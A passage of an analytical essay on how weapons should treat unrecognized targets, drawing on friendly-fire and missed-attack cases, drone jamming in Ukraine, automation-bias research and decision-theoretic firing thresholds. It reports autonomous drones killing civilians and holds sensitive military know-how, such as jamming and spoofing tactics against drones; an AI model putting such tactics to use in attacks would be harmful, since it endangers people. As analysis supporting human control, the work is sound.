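After the Tornado shootdown, commanders improvised a more cautious default. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready. This was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again before firing.

On April 2 Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his carrier in an F/A-18. There are two accounts of how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official summary. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake. Each unit's report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

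In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false missile track, and there was no real missile to confuse with the jet. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted meeting point, searched for a ballistic missile, and found the F/A-18.

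In both accounts, people and software were confident that the target was a ballistic missile. The official summary did not explain how anyone could mistake an aircraft for something so much faster, but the false track in Hawley's account would explain it. If the same interference was misleading all the batteries, their agreement was also much weaker evidence than the operators thought. But Hawley was writing 14 years later, and the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Hawley also recalls an Army board recommending a reprimand for the officer, whereas Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

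If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because an officer gave the "ready" command to prepare the system, without knowing that it would also make the system fire. A default of holding fire is unreliable if an operator can end it unknowingly.

### What the Defense Science Board recommended

The Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But it criticized the operating procedure as suited to heavy missile attacks, when there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

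Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. Hawley instead divides the two mistakes by Patriot's 11 engagements, which gives 18 percent. Both figures are correct. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 percent of engagements, and the automatic mode would have looked like an obvious choice.

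The Board made recommendations in several areas:

- The military should find and fix the faults in Mode 4 IFF. Exercises had already shown that it performed poorly, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Air-defence systems should share and match their tracks, because a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The Board also wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.
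- Operators should have more oversight and control of major actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

The last recommendation is hard to reconcile with the reason for the automatic mode. The Board itself expected Patriot to face missiles and aircraft at the same time in future wars, when operators would have the most to sort out and the least time. The Air Force had already tried a stricter rule after White's death, barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule was never tested against one.

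The U.S. Army made changes. Its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and software that better identifies objects and matches tracks. Hawley adds that the Army had begun teaching trainees to question the system's classifications but had not lengthened their training much.

### USS Gettysburg

The best documented recent case occurred in the Red Sea on December 22, 2024, local time, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces. One missile destroyed the first jet after its crew ejected. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's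 investigation.

People on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew then took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles of the kind the Houthis had been firing. This inference would have been reasonable if every friendly aircraft had landed. The gun's classifier made a similar mistake with the ultralight.

The crew of USS Gettysburg had little chance to notice their mistake because several sources of information they thought were working were degraded at once. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports repeated faults in the ship's IFF and in Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF had failed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before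 the engagement, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble.

Investigators still judged the captain's decision to shoot wrong on the information he had. Someone radioed the ship to stop shooting, but the battle watch captain did not order a halt for almost five minutes. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to poor joint training, weak backup among the crew and lack of cohesion, and omits the equipment faults. Those faults affected other ships too. TWZ quotes a Navy officer who said the IFF problem existed "across the board", and another who said more than $55 million had been spent on Aegis fixes since the incident.

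### Attackers that nobody stopped

On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew had known about the jet for some time, but Iraq was not hostile to the United States and its aircraft often flew nearby. The crew radioed the pilot and got no answer. The ship's radar never showed the missiles, and a lookout saw them only moments before they hit. The ship's Phalanx gun, which can fire at incoming missiles by itself, was on standby. The gun might not have helped, since the ship's superstructure may have blocked its line of fire.

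The first missile fired at the Stark had about 22 nautical miles (41 kilometres) to travel. At roughly 315 metres per second, that took a little over two minutes, which was enough time to switch on a gun. The Navy's investigation faulted the captain and his officers for not treating the jet as a possible threat. Afterwards the Navy stressed its captains' duty to defend their ships, which probably made the Vincennes's crew quicker to fire the following year. Both crews radioed an aircraft and got no answer. The Stark's crew was not alarmed by the silence, but the Vincennes's crew took it as a sign of attack.

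During the 1991 Gulf War, a Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery that should have engaged the missile did not fire because its software had dropped the target. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, uses the case as an illustration.

Congressional auditors traced the failure to the battery's clock. It counted time in tenths of a second, and the computer stored one tenth as a binary number with the end cut off, losing about 0.000000095 seconds per count. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, so the total error was about 0.34 seconds. A Scud moving at 1,700 metres per second travels nearly 600 metres in that time. After first detecting the missile, the radar searched for it in the wrong place and found nothing, so the software discarded the detection as false.

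The designers had expected crews to move a Patriot often and run it for hours at a time, not days. The system did not detect that it was operating outside the conditions it was designed for. It dropped tracks it could not confirm, which is usually sensible, as the false track in 2003 showed, but in Dhahran it dropped the track of a real missile.

### Tower 22: three accounts of one drone

On January 28, 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 people at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. The first explanation came a day later, when *Enemy drone that hit US base in Jordan* (Martinez, Flaherty and Kingston, 2024) cited two officials who confirmed that troops had probably mistaken the attacking drone for an American one returning to base. The following week, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* (Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, 2024) reported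 an initial military assessment that nobody had detected the drone, perhaps because it flew so low.

The Army's investigation does not fully support either version. According to a Washington Post article in Stars and Stripes (2025), the radar did detect the attacking drone. At 5:31 a.m., four minutes before the explosion, the screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team and its camera were following an American drone as it landed, so the team seems to have been distracted by that drone rather than to have mistaken the attacker for it. Some troops said they never saw the attacker on their screens, and recalled two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

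Investigators blamed the watch team for failing "to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". But the radars did not classify objects as drones or anything else, so every unfamiliar object needed a person's attention. The night crew was exhausted and did not feel empowered to make important decisions. About 90 minutes earlier, the base had received a warning that militias were discussing an attack.

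Tower 22 had nothing that could shoot a drone down, so it did not strictly hold fire. Army Central had refused its request for such a system four months earlier. The base had electronic equipment for disabling or diverting drones, and an alarm. Four minutes was enough time to wake people and send them to the bunkers. An alarm set off by a bird wakes people needlessly, and after too many of them people would stay in bed, but it kills nobody. A system that cannot classify an object can therefore warn people before it has any basis for shooting.

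### Kuwait in 2026

During the war with Iran, air defences in Kuwait missed an attack and fired in error a day apart. On March 1, 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba. Radar never detected it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report on the Army's investigation. ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) confirms that the investigation did not recommend disciplining anyone. No default response to unrecognized inputs could have helped, because the defences received no input.

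On March 2, during heavy Iranian attacks, friendly fire destroyed three American F-15E jets over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. Central Command first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Later reports, including AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, suggested that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. In September, Valduga (2026) found in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. If a pilot fired the missiles, the incident is weak evidence about ground-based weapons.

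The same applies to an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

### The cases that leave no wreckage

Investigators usually open a case because somebody died or an aircraft crashed. If a crew holds fire on an unidentified object that turns out to be an airliner, the plane lands safely and nobody writes a report. The record therefore contains many mistaken shots, some mistaken decisions to hold fire, and hardly any correct decisions to hold fire.

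Researchers can add to the imbalance through the cases they choose. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, has four case studies, all about firing in error: Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, flight PS752 and the Patriot shootdowns. A reader who knew only these cases would conclude that air defences should hold fire more often, without having seen an example of the harm that holding fire can cause.

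In 2003, Patriot batteries fired at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, and they engaged every missile that threatened the areas they were defending. Judging the crews' caution would also require knowing how often the system labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew did not fire, but the public reports do not give that number. The crews would have caught half of the software's errors if they held fire in two such cases, and 99.5 percent if they held fire in 398.

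There were probably some close calls in which crews almost fired in error. A reporter named Riggs, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, described Patriot screens in 2003 that showed incoming missiles where there were friendly aircraft or nothing at all. At one command post, a technician from the manufacturer burst in shouting, "Don't shoot!" Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of similar close calls in 1991. The public knows that the Gettysburg targeted a third jet only because the ship had just shot down another one.

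Part of the record is also secret. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the Army withheld more than half of the 4,500 pages on Tower 22. Threats that defences miss may also go uncounted when the attack fails, because a drone that crashes in the desert beyond a base is unlikely to prompt an inquiry. Nobody can therefore use these cases to estimate how often either error happens.

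### What the cases show about unrecognized inputs

Few of the objects in these incidents were new. Airliners, Tornados and F/A-18s were all familiar to the people who shot at them. The errors came from mistaking one familiar kind of object for another, or from identifying an aircraft correctly but misjudging its pilot's intentions, as the crew of the Stark did.

The most commonly proposed default is to hold fire on anything the system does not recognize. This default clearly applies to only two of the eight incidents in the table. On the Gettysburg, it could have saved a jet if the crew had acted on the label "unknown". At Tower 22, the object stayed unknown, and a gun with this default would have let the drone through. The default would not have applied in the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, because the system had assigned a confident label. The crews of the Vincennes and the Iranian launcher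 also thought they knew what they were looking at.

Limits on firing that hold however a target is labelled would have applied in more of these cases. Safe return corridors could have protected the Tornado and perhaps the F/A-18. A ban on firing into civil airways would have protected Iran Air 655, but not PS752 if the launcher was measuring directions wrongly. An enemy could also use such a corridor to approach.

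The comparison with future weapons is also inexact because engineers wrote Patriot's classification limits by hand. Investigators could read those limits and see why a descending Tornado matched them, but they may find it much harder to explain why a trained network gave an ultralight 96 points. Panic like that of the Vincennes's crew would not affect a network, but the same mistake might recur at every base that used it.

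Tests come closer than wars to showing what happens in truly new situations. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like the 2003 shootdowns still occurred in operational tests of Patriot's software upgrades. He said they were particularly common when events did not go as planned and operators faced situations they had neither seen nor trained for.

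## Asking a human operator as the default

When a weapon detects something it cannot classify, asking a human operator can avoid the choice between firing and holding fire only if the question reaches the operator and the answer comes back in time. The operator also needs information that the machine lacks, and must be able and willing to disagree with it.

None of this helps when the weapon misrecognizes an object with high confidence, because it then asks nothing.

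### Jamming and the link

In the war in Ukraine, drones can lose radio contact with their operators. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that block signals within about 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment. A drone attacking that equipment loses contact with its pilot just before impact. Hills, buildings and Ukraine's own jammers can also cut the signal.

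Manufacturers responded with target lock. The pilot finds and confirms a target through the drone's camera, and software then flies the drone into it without needing the link. According to CSIS, this kind of autonomous navigation raised strike success rates from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Manufacturers supplied some of the evidence, but even a much smaller improvement would explain the demand. A pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025) thought a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent Russian tank would have been impossible without AI guidance. Reuters reported that Ukraine's position is that a human must make any decision to strike.

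With target lock, the pilot chooses the target but can lose contact with the drone before it arrives. Suppose a drone locks on from 1 kilometre away and flies at 20 metres per second, so it takes 50 seconds to arrive. If a jammer blocks the signal over the last 300 metres, the pilot can call off the attack only during the first 35 seconds, minus a signal delay that can reach two or three seconds. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target in the last 15 seconds, the drone cannot ask the pilot whether to continue.

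By 2026, Ukraine was using such weapons in large numbers. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that it had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. The Hornet stays in contact through a Starlink terminal, but a sharp manoeuvre or steep dive can break the connection even without a jammer, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, quoted in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). He added that an operator still chooses the target.

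Software made more of the targeting decision in a Russian drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone towards a specific gas station and that it selected a target on its own in the final stretch. Its software had reportedly been trained to recognize propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. Other recovered Russian drones had no remote-control antennas, so they could not contact an operator. A link to an operator might not have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia, though, because operators had chosen the gas station.

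Weaker evidence suggests that Ukraine has gone further. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a drone developer's claim that ten drones cut their own link near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, then found and killed Russian soldiers without human input. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim.

Armies can also get around jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot disrupt, so jamming does not push every army towards autonomy. Drones with these cables now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). But a cable can snag, and its length limits the drone's range, so it cannot help a Hornet flying more than 200 kilometres.

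### Seconds left against a sea-skimming missile

A ship's gun can be wired to its crew, so jamming matters less, but the crew may have very little time. A missile flying just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. A common approximation for the distance at which radar can first detect it, in kilometres, is

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, d is about 27.6 kilometres.

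Suppose the ship has to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, the software needs 10 seconds to establish a track and try to classify it, and the ship's interceptor averages 900 metres per second. The interceptor then needs 5.6 seconds to reach the meeting point. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the 22.6 kilometres to that point in about 75 seconds, which leaves roughly 60 seconds to ask someone. The table repeats the calculation for a faster missile and for a radar that does not pick the missile out from the waves until it is 10 kilometres away:

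| Distance at detection | Missile speed | Time until impact | Time left for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6 km | 300 m/s | 92 s | 60 s |
| 27.6 km | 900 m/s | 31 s | 10 s |
| 10 km | 300 m/s | 33 s | 1 s |
| 10 km | 900 m/s | 11 s | None |

These times allow only one shot. If the crew wants a chance to fire again after a miss, they have to answer sooner.

An alert crew could use 60 seconds to check whether a friendly aircraft is overdue, but might need ten seconds just to find the right display. In a driving-simulator experiment published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to read a newspaper or monitor an automated car until it prompted them to take over. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control, and reading generally slowed them down. The situations were not urgent, so a sailor on watch might respond faster. But the sailor has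 to work out what a strange object is, while the drivers only had to take the wheel of a car.

### Whether the operator knows anything new

Waiting for an operator is worthwhile only if the operator can use information or knowledge that the machine lacks. The crew at the base could telephone the nearest airfield and learn that an ultralight is overdue. They might also recognize its shape, because people know about many things that are missing from the gun's training data. But if the camera shows a blur and the crew has no other source of information, they can only guess from the same image as the software.

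Long experience with a system can also make its operators' judgment less independent of it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three non-military experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The bias also carried over to ambiguous cases. If the same happens to gun crews, an operator who has spent six months watching the gun label slow aircraft as drones may also mistake the ultralight for a drone.

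### Whether the operator will disagree

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. It causes errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Asking an operator about unfamiliar objects could make omissions more likely. A crew that expects the gun to ask about anything odd has less reason to watch the other objects, including an ultralight that scores 96.

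*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment with military participants. The experiment tested 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, who had taken the same test in nine countries in 2022. Participants used the wings and tail of pictured aircraft to decide whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft in partly obscured images, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation could be wrong.

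The cadets changed their answer in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, and the public in 23 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to bias and had better-calibrated trust in algorithms, possibly because of their training.

They may be right, but the switching rates are weak evidence for their view. The rates combine good and bad advice, from people as well as machines, so they include cases in which switching was correct. The cadets also identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public. There were only two possible answers, so the public did barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

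Bad advice can do a lot of damage when people follow it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which participants identified simulated targets and then received random feedback from a robot, which lowered their accuracy by about 20 percent. They were more reluctant to reverse a judgment that someone was a civilian ally than a judgment that someone was an enemy, so unreliable advice may be less likely to lead people to kill than to stop them from killing. This asymmetry would help the ultralight's pilot if the operator first judged the aircraft to be civilian, but it would endanger the people on the base if the object was an attack drone.

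Professional operators may resist bad advice better than volunteers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all had experts doing tasks from their own field, and among the nine that did, the evidence was much weaker where experts did realistic work. Many of the other participants were online workers paid to get through tasks quickly. I would therefore not assume that a trained crew will approve a system's recommendations without checking them.

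Rare failures remain a problem even for experts. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. After a gun correctly identifies 999 familiar objects, its crew is therefore more likely to accept its suggestion about an unfamiliar one.

Operators can err the other way too, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they disregarded correct altitude data.

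Institutions also affect whether an operator can disagree with the system. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that armies can formally require human approval of every strike while time pressure, opaque software and a high volume of targets leave people unable to exercise judgment. Their evidence from current wars comes largely from press reports, and some of it is disputed. The mechanism is still plausible, particularly when operators have to explain every refusal but no approvals.

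### One operator and many systems

A single gun may rarely need help, but an operator who supervises ten of them gets ten guns' worth of questions. Suppose each gun sends one flag every five minutes on average, at random times, and an operator needs 30 seconds on average to review one. The operator can then handle two flags a minute. In the standard model of a single queue, the average time from flag to answer is

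W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of flags that the operator can handle per minute and λ is the number that arrive. The crew has two minutes from when the ultralight is 3 kilometres away, so the last column gives the share of answers that take longer than that:

| Guns per operator | Flags per minute | Average time to an answer | Answers after 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 33 seconds | 3% |
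| 5 | 1.0 | 1 minute | 14% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.5 minutes | 45% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 5 minutes | 67% |
| 10 | 2.0 | Keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

Going from eight guns to nine doubles the wait, although it adds only about an eighth to the operator's work. An operator with nine guns still has nothing to review about 10 percent of the time, so a commander looking at the daily average might conclude that the arrangement works.

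Flags arrive in clusters. Dust or a new drone model can trigger flags from every gun in an area at once, so the queue is likely to be longest during an attack. An operator could clear it by spending five seconds on each flag, but then the review would be worth very little.

### When nobody answers

A weapon's question to its operator can go unanswered because an enemy has jammed the link, the operator is busy, or time has run out. The weapon therefore needs a second default for when no answer comes, and its designers must again choose between firing and holding fire. American weapons that trigger the termination clause must stay stopped until an operator replies, but other militaries have made different choices.

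A cautious default is easy to exploit if the enemy can trigger it at will. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) includes a description by a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" of how Russian drones respond to jamming. Some fly on, and others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. His unit learned to switch its jammer off when a drone turned back and on again when it advanced, which kept the drone circling until it ran out of fuel.

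The Russian Shahed attack drone has a less cautious default. After losing remote guidance, it normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser quoted in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). When 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs on December 2, killing nine people, Beskrestnov said that Russia was using a different algorithm and that the jammed drones were striking essentially "anywhere", guided by their own systems. He was describing an enemy's software on the day of the attack, so the details may be wrong. If his account is right, jamming kept the drones from their assigned targets, but they still endangered people under their new flight paths.

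An enemy may also answer in the operator's place. Secret's unit posed as the operator of Russian drones and sent them false commands, one of which, for a time, made them disconnect and fall to the ground. A weapon that asks for permission to fire therefore has to authenticate the reply, or the enemy could grant it.

Designers also have to decide how long the weapon waits for an answer. If the gun must hit an object at least 500 metres from the fence and needs 10 seconds to aim and fire, an ultralight 3 kilometres away at 25 metres per second gives the operator 90 seconds. A fixed two-minute limit would be too long here, and a fixed ten-second limit would waste most of the time available. If the operator's console automatically confirms that the question has appeared on the screen, the gun can distinguish a broken link from a busy operator, and pass a busy operator's question to someone else.

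### What supporters of consultation propose

Supporters of human control can reply that most of these problems come from poor design and staffing. Better interfaces are the cheapest remedy. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs get people to think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. For the ultralight at 45 points, the gun could show the crew the camera image, the track and the transponder result, and reveal its own scores only after they had answered. This should make the crew less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, though it would add a few seconds.

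Prior authorization lets people decide when they have time to think. Target lock already does this for a single target that the pilot has seen. For unfamiliar objects, the crew might decide each morning that the gun may fire at anything that comes within 500 metres, sends no transponder reply and ignores a warning flare. They would know that day's air traffic, which the factory could not. But an ultralight without a transponder would meet all three conditions if it came that close and its pilot did not understand the flare. Because the crew approves a category without seeing the object, their rule is still a default for unrecognized inputs, although one set by people on the spot. It is probably better than a default that a contractor chose years earlier.

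Adding a second operator to the queue from nine guns cuts the average time to an answer from 5 minutes to about 38 seconds in the same model. But militaries often want autonomy so that they can use fewer people. A representative of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told reporters that autonomous functions let one operator control more systems, which 24 Канал describes as especially important for a country that is outnumbered. An army that buys autonomous guns to reduce crews is unlikely to reassign the freed crew members to answer requests from the guns.

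### Where asking works

Asking an operator works best in slow engagements against fixed objects. Suppose a loitering munition with 40 minutes of fuel finds a structure 15 kilometres behind the front that matches nothing in its library. It can circle while an operator compares the image with last month's satellite pictures and calls a unit that knows the area. A ten-minute wait uses a quarter of the fuel. The munition is also more likely to have a working link while it circles at a distance than during its final dive, when it may enter a jammer's range.

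It is also less of a problem here if the operator doesn't answer, because the munition can hold fire and the structure will probably still be there tomorrow. But waiting may harm the operator's side even when the object is stationary, as with a parked rocket launcher that is about to fire.

The operator's approval can become outdated even here, so the munition should send a new image and request approval again before it dives, while it still has a link to the operator.

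## Choosing a default when both firing and holding fire can kill

When no operator can answer in time, a weapon's designers have to decide in advance whether it fires at an object it cannot identify. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a simple rule if they know how likely the object is to be hostile, but they usually don't know that for a new kind of object.

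### When firing has the lower expected loss

Let p be the probability that an object is hostile. M is the loss if the weapon holds fire and the object attacks (a missed threat), and F is the loss if the weapon fires at something harmless (a false engagement). Assume for now that a shot always stops an attacker and that holding fire on a harmless object costs nothing. Firing is then a mistake only if the object is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. Holding fire is a mistake only if the object is hostile, so its expected loss is pM. Firing has the lower expected loss if

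(1 − p)F < pM

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Doctors use a threshold of the same form. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski, 2021) derives it for the choice between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, when treatment helps the sick and harms the healthy. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces the idea in medicine to papers by Pauker and Kassirer from 1975 and 1980. It also cites an American guideline that recommends considering preventive medication once a patient's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66 percent. At that threshold, most of the patients who qualify would not have developed the cancer in those five years. A weapon that followed the formula could likewise fire at objects that were probably harmless, because the formula does not require p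 to exceed one half.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M, so any threshold a programme office picks implies a ratio. If the gun's scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 90 would mean treating a false engagement as nine times as bad as a missed threat, and a threshold of 99 would mean treating it as 99 times as bad.

The scores are not true probabilities, so test results are a better guide. In the invented year at the base, raising the required score from 90 to 99 meant three fewer attacks on civilian aircraft and 150 more drones let through. The higher setting is better only if one attack on a civilian aircraft is worse than 50 missed drones. Officials can debate that comparison openly, whereas a choice between 90 and 99 sounds like a technical matter.

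### Two objects approaching the same ship

Suppose a crewed ship detects an object that may be an attacking missile or an airliner. The numbers are illustrative. An unopposed missile would kill 20 sailors on average, and a shot stops 80 percent of missiles, so firing at a real one saves an average of 16 lives, which is M. The airliner would have 290 people on board, and a shot would bring it down 90 percent of the time, so firing at it would kill an average of 261 people, which is F.

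An hour later the ship detects something that is either an armed drone or an unmanned decoy. Firing at a decoy kills nobody, but it uses up an interceptor. If having one fewer interceptor raises a later attack's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and that attack would kill 20 people if it succeeded, F is 2.

| The object may be | M | F | Fire if p exceeds | Expected loss from firing at p = 0.5 | Expected loss from holding fire at p = 0.5 |
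|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An airliner | 16 | 261 | 0.94 | 130.5 | 8 |
| An unmanned decoy | 16 | 2 | 0.11 | 1 | 8 |

The ship, the crew and the probability of an attack are the same in both cases, but the rule leads to opposite decisions. The decision therefore also depends on what the object might be if it is harmless, which a system that reports only "unrecognized" leaves out. Sensors can sometimes narrow this down without identifying the object. For example, an unrecognized object with a wingspan under a metre almost certainly carries no passengers.

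### Adding the option to ask

Asking an operator is a third option, but the delay causes harm D. If the operator always answers correctly, asking does the least harm when D is smaller than both (1 − p)F and pM, that is, when p lies between D/M and 1 − D/F.

With D at 1, the ship should ask about the possible airliner if p is between 0.06 and 0.996, which covers nearly every value of p. For the possible decoy, it should ask if p is between 0.06 and 0.5 and fire above that. If D rises to 2, it should never ask about the possible decoy, because the better of firing and holding fire never has an expected loss above 1.8.

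This is a version of Chow's rule, named after C.-K. Chow, whose 1957 and 1970 papers on recognition errors are cited in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025). In the simplest form, every error carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of c. With two classes, the program abstains if the probability of either class is between c and 1 − c (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for abstaining vary from case to case. That suits a weapon better, since a ten-second delay does little harm when an object is two minutes away but may lose the ship when it is 12 seconds away.

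The calculation changes if operators make mistakes. Suppose the ship's operator gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time for both kinds of object, and p is 0.5 for the possible airliner. Asking then has an expected loss of 14.85, made up of 1 for the delay, 13.05 for airliners wrongly shot at and 0.8 for missiles wrongly ignored. Holding fire without asking has an expected loss of 8. Asking an operator who is right nine times out of ten can therefore make things worse if every "yes" permits the weapon to fire. It would be better to require stronger evidence for a "yes" than for a "no".

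Designers who can't quantify the harm from delay can instead cap the number of questions the system asks. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that minimizes the harm from errors while keeping the share of rejected cases below a set limit. Such a cap could keep an operator who supervises nine guns from receiving more questions than one person can answer. But it would hold only on average, so the queue could still grow during an attack.

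### What changes when the object is new

Chow's rule gives the best results only if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification* calls impossible in practice. The problem is worse with unfamiliar objects, because the probabilities compare only the classes the classifier knows. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs a case where the best rule rejects every input and Chow's rule accepts them all.

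Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, worked out what the best rule looks like when familiar and new inputs arrive together. The system should compute

s = r + kg

and abstain if s is above a cutoff. Here r is the expected loss from a wrong label if the object is familiar. The ratio g measures how typical the reading is of new objects compared with familiar ones, and k reflects how much the designers care about catching new objects.

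For the ultralight that scored 96 as an attack drone, r is 0.04. Suppose k is 1 and the cutoff is 0.5. If readings like this are 50 times as typical of familiar objects as of new ones, g is 0.02, s is 0.06 and the gun accepts the label. If they are three times as typical of new objects as of familiar ones, g is 3, s is 3.04 and the gun abstains. The classifier's score is 96 in both cases, so the decision must also depend on g.

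This rule has the same limit as the detectors, since Franc and colleagues proved that no method can reliably learn the rule from familiar examples alone. Their method adds unlabeled recordings from real use, which contain both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the base recorded everything its radar detected for a month, the gun might learn that ultralights fly nearby, but the recordings would not help with a drone that first appeared the month after.

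Even a system that correctly flags an object as new has no reliable value of p. Engineers may be able to say only that p lies in a range. Philosophers and statisticians have studied such "imprecise" probabilities for decades, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists them among four major challenges to the theory that people should always maximize expected value. *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin, 1983) represented a person's beliefs by a set of probability measures and a measure of how reliable they are.

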